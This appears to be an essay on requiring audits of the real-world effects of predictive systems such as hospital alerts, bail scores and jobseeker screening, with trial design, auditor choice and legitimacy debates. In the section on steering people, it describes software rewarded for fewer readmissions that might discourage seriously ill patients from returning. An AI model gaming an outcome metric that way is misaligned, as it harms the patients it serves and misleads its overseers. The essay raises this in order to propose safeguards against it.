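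Delaying a useful system also does harm. If an alert would prevent 20 deaths a year in a hospital, a one-year trial that withholds it for half the patients would prevent only ten. If the alert would instead cause 20 deaths a year, the same trial would avoid ten of them in its first year and, provided the hospital then stops using the alert, 20 in every later year. Hospitals that lack the staff to install an alert everywhere at once could randomise the order of installation with very little delay.

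Waiting for ordinary monitoring to reveal harm is also risky because, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note, people may already have suffered by the time an organisation detects it. This is an argument for a limited trial before full release.

A duty to audit could also delay systems indefinitely if it required proof that they met some absolute standard of good enough. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, call such a standard a movable goalpost. They would ask only that a system do better than the organisation's present practice. They add that many organisations resist this comparison because it exposes how informal and biased that practice is.

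Holding forecasters responsible for the effects of their warnings could also lead them to issue fewer. Suppose an evacuation causes two deaths in traffic accidents and saves ten people from a flood. People will know who died, but nobody can identify the ten who were saved. An official blamed for the two deaths may hesitate to issue the next warning. An audit that included the lives saved would support the warning, and the same method could show the harm caused by failing to warn. But the official would need to trust the auditor to count both the deaths and the lives saved. This is another reason to exempt public warnings from any audit requirement that carries penalties.

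### Would systems learn to steer people?

A system rewarded for improving outcomes may do so in ways nobody wanted. Suppose a hospital pays a vendor for reducing readmissions, and the vendor's software learns which messages to send after discharge. Messages that remind patients to take their medicine could reduce readmissions, but so could messages that discourage patients from returning when they are seriously ill.

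The philosopher Donal Khosrowi distinguishes two responses to predictions that change outcomes. As Fybish and Susnjak describe them, the appraisal view treats such effects as potentially good, and the mitigation view tries to counteract them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory. If modellers value good effects, their values may shape the predictions and make them less credible. An epidemic forecaster who exaggerates to save lives may succeed once and then lose the public's trust. But if modellers only try to cancel the effects, they may give up benefits such as preventing an outbreak through a warning.

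Supporters of audits can reply that measuring a system's effects does not require training it to improve them. Developers can keep training a model for accuracy while someone else measures what happens to patients. Ignoring effects also would not prevent a system from steering events, since a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy can score better by making events more predictable.

This reply works only if the audit does not become a target in some other way. Suppose a firm audits ten versions of a system and keeps the one with the best result. If none of the ten has any effect and each estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, the best will appear to improve outcomes by about 1.5 points. If some versions reduce readmissions by scaring patients away, this procedure will tend to select them, even though the firm never trained any version to do so.

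Auditors can reduce the danger by testing the chosen version on new cases and by measuring outcomes that steering would make worse, such as deaths at home after discharge. Regulators can also consider what a system can do. A program that writes to patients has many more ways to manipulate people than a sepsis model that produces only a number.

People also respond to measurement. Liu and colleagues report that child welfare workers have altered an algorithm's inputs to get the result they wanted, and that hospitals ranked by average patient outcomes may avoid high-risk patients. A randomised comparison gives hospitals less reason to avoid these patients, because turning them away would lower the death rate both with and without the alert, and so would do little to make the alert look effective.

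### More capacity or better targeting

A system can improve on present practice and still be a poor use of money. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare two ways for an agency to find more of the people in greatest need. It can improve its predictions, or it can screen more people with the predictions it has. Their prediction-access ratio is

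PAR = (gain from screening more people) / (gain from better prediction).

The ratio compares the gain from screening a larger share of the population with the gain from an equal increase in R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. The gain is the increase in the share of the worst-off whom the agency finds. If the ratio is 2, screening one more percentage point of the population finds twice as many additional people among the worst-off as raising R² by one point. The agency should then expand screening unless that costs more than twice as much. The choice therefore depends on both prices, which may be very different, as well as on the ratio.

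In a simplified model with bell-shaped distributions, small increases in screening capacity do at least as much good as equal increases in R² over a wide range of conditions. This is true, for example, when predictions explain 15% to 85% of the variation, the target group makes up 3% to 50% of the population, and the agency can screen no more people than the group contains. Better prediction does more good when existing predictions explain almost nothing, or when they are nearly perfect and the agency can screen exactly as many people as it wants to find.

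The researchers then used German records covering 553,980 periods of unemployment. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed out of work, and about 15% of the periods lasted more than a year. An employment office that screened the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment would find 28% of the long-term unemployed. If it screened 25%, it would find 56%. Among 10,000 jobseekers, of whom 1,500 would be out of work for more than a year, going from 10% to 25% would take 1,500 more screenings and find another 420 of the long-term unemployed. The office would have to screen about 40% of jobseekers to find three-quarters of the long-term unemployed.

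Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tried a small decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper. It reduced the share found by only 1% to 8%, which the office could make up by screening a few more people. An audit that compared the complex model only with having no model would leave out this simpler option.

These results assume that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. That is reasonable for job advice but not for child protection investigations or jail. They also count how many people are found without measuring how many are helped. An audit should therefore compare a system with at least one other use of the same money, such as more training places or better courses. The audit's own budget should be compared with other uses too, since an employment office could spend it on another caseworker.

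### People disagree about which outcomes count

Suppose a trial of a bail score gives these results for each 1,000 defendants:

| Outcome | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Jailed before trial | 300 | 250 |
| Missed a court date | 120 | 128 |
| Arrested for a violent crime | 20 | 21 |

Someone who cares most about liberty may approve of the score because 50 fewer people go to jail, while someone who cares most about preventing violence may reject it. No statistical method can determine who is right. De Unánue and Sobrino think that models should be judged by their effects, but they accept that choosing whose goals to use is political and would leave that choice to the people with a stake in the result.

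The audit is useful despite the disagreement, because both people can accept the table and use it to see what they disagree about. A single score combining the three rows would hide the choice of how to weigh them. Measuring only accuracy also involves value judgements. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) argues that a focus on accuracy is not neutral and can harm the people whose behaviour a system predicts.

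Deciding what goes in the table is a value judgement. Liu and colleagues warn that organisations pay most attention to what they can count, and so may undervalue a person's dignity or autonomy. A defendant may mind being judged by an unexplained number even if it leads to release. Interviews and complaints can show how people experienced the process, though those experiences are hard to weigh against missed court dates.

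A prediction can also affect decisions other than the one it was made for. Liu and colleagues mention that employers have used credit scores in hiring, and that pretrial risk scores can influence plea bargaining. An audit could not follow every such use, but it could cover the main decision and any other use the organisation knows of. Publishing the list of outcomes before the results are known would stop the organisation from dropping the embarrassing ones. Consulting people subject to the decisions could add outcomes that its managers had not considered.

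### When good average effects are not enough

Wang and colleagues imagine a state that abolishes its age limit for driving and instead refuses licences to applicants whom a model rates as likely to have an accident. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10% more teenagers with licences. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so the policy favours some racial and economic groups. Some families move to richer areas to improve their scores, and rejected applicants can't find out what counted against them. In the story, the safety gains soon disappear. Many people would object even if the gains lasted, because a careful 16-year-old could be refused a licence because of where they live.

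That objection goes beyond the main argument of Wang and colleagues, who claim that such systems fail to deliver what their developers promise. They examined eight systems used in areas such as bail, hiring and lending, and looked for seven flaws:

- predictions that do not lead to good decisions;
- proxy outcomes;
- training data that do not match the place of use;
- limits on how well anyone can predict people's lives;
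- unequal errors between groups;
- no adequate way to contest a decision;
- people changing their behaviour to get a better score.

"Against Predictive Optimization" reports at least partial evidence of every flaw it describes in every system it examines. For one life insurance system, all the evidence was partial or circumstantial. The 2023 draft calls predictive optimization as a whole "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 journal version says its problems cause it to "fail on its own terms".

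If a system did well in an audit of effects, that would partly rebut this argument, because it would be evidence that the system's predictions led to better decisions. A good result would not address a further concern that Wang and colleagues raise more briefly. They suggest that legitimacy may also require open deliberation about competing values, and they object that these systems move authority from public representatives to technical experts.

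*What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) argues that advice to a decision-maker is legitimate only if its justification convinces its intended audience and results from an active search for as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. By that standard, a score used by a court could be illegitimate if its assumptions were hidden, even if it reduced crime and the number of people in jail.

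An audit of effects cannot settle whether a predictive task is legitimate, so that question should come first. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes questions for developers to discuss before they build a system, including this one. The law can also ban a practice regardless of its average effects. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime.

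But rejecting a system leaves some other practice in its place, which may be just as hard to challenge. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if no alternative, including switching it off, would fix its problems without causing other serious harm. An audit can provide evidence about the harm an alternative might cause.

As an alternative, they suggest a partial lottery, in which an institution sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among the applicants who meet it. They think this could suit university places or research grants, but not decisions such as bail, where equal treatment matters more. Like a randomised trial, a lottery would also make effects much easier to measure.

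### Designing a duty

A single rule for every predictive system would be too strict for staffing forecasts or too lax for bail scores. Fybish and Susnjak propose a matrix that rates a system by how strongly its predictions influence outcomes and how serious that influence could be. They designed it to help practitioners choose safeguards, but a regulator could use these ratings to decide when to require a trial. Wang and colleagues would also demand more justification when a public body makes the decision, when people have no alternative, and when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity.

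| System | Possible duty |
|---|---|
| Forecast of hospital arrivals | Accuracy audit, with written evidence for an exemption |
| Ward alert that may affect deaths | Randomised trial or rollout, shared among hospitals |
| Bail or child protection score | Review of legitimacy, then a trial of showing the score, with linked outcomes |

A large change to the model, the threshold or the response should trigger a new review. Otherwise an organisation could pass the audit with one system and then use another.

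The choice of auditor involves a trade-off between knowledge and independence.

| Who audits | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's own staff | Know the work and hold the records | May not want to report failure |
| The vendor | Can combine data from many customers | Profits from a good result |
| An outside firm paid by the organisation | Brings expertise in evaluation | May soften its findings to be hired again |
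| A public body | Has nothing to sell and can organise joint trials | Needs money, staff and access to records |

A public body seems the best choice for small agencies. If 200 counties each paid $5,000 a year, it would have $1 million for shared trials, and no county would choose its own auditor. Vendors could contribute in proportion to their sales, though they would probably pass on some of the cost. A large hospital group could run its own trial if an outsider approved the plan and could check the data. Liu and colleagues warn that vendor secrecy and procurement arrangements can make evaluation impossible, so a public agency should secure access to scores and model versions before it signs a contract.

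The duty should also specify in advance what will follow from each result. If the whole interval around the estimate lies in the range of serious harm, the organisation should switch the system off. If the system has no effect, the organisation could change the display or the treatment, whichever is at fault, and test it again.

Inconclusive results will be common, and if a rule ignored them, a bad system could stay in use because the evidence was weak. A hospital could keep using a cheap ward alert while it joined a larger trial. If a court uses a score that can lead to people being detained, the law could set a deadline after which the court must stop using it unless there is reasonable evidence of benefit.

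Organisations should have to publish the results of every audit. If they published only the favourable ones, a county choosing a risk score could see ten studies that found a benefit and never learn of twenty that found none.
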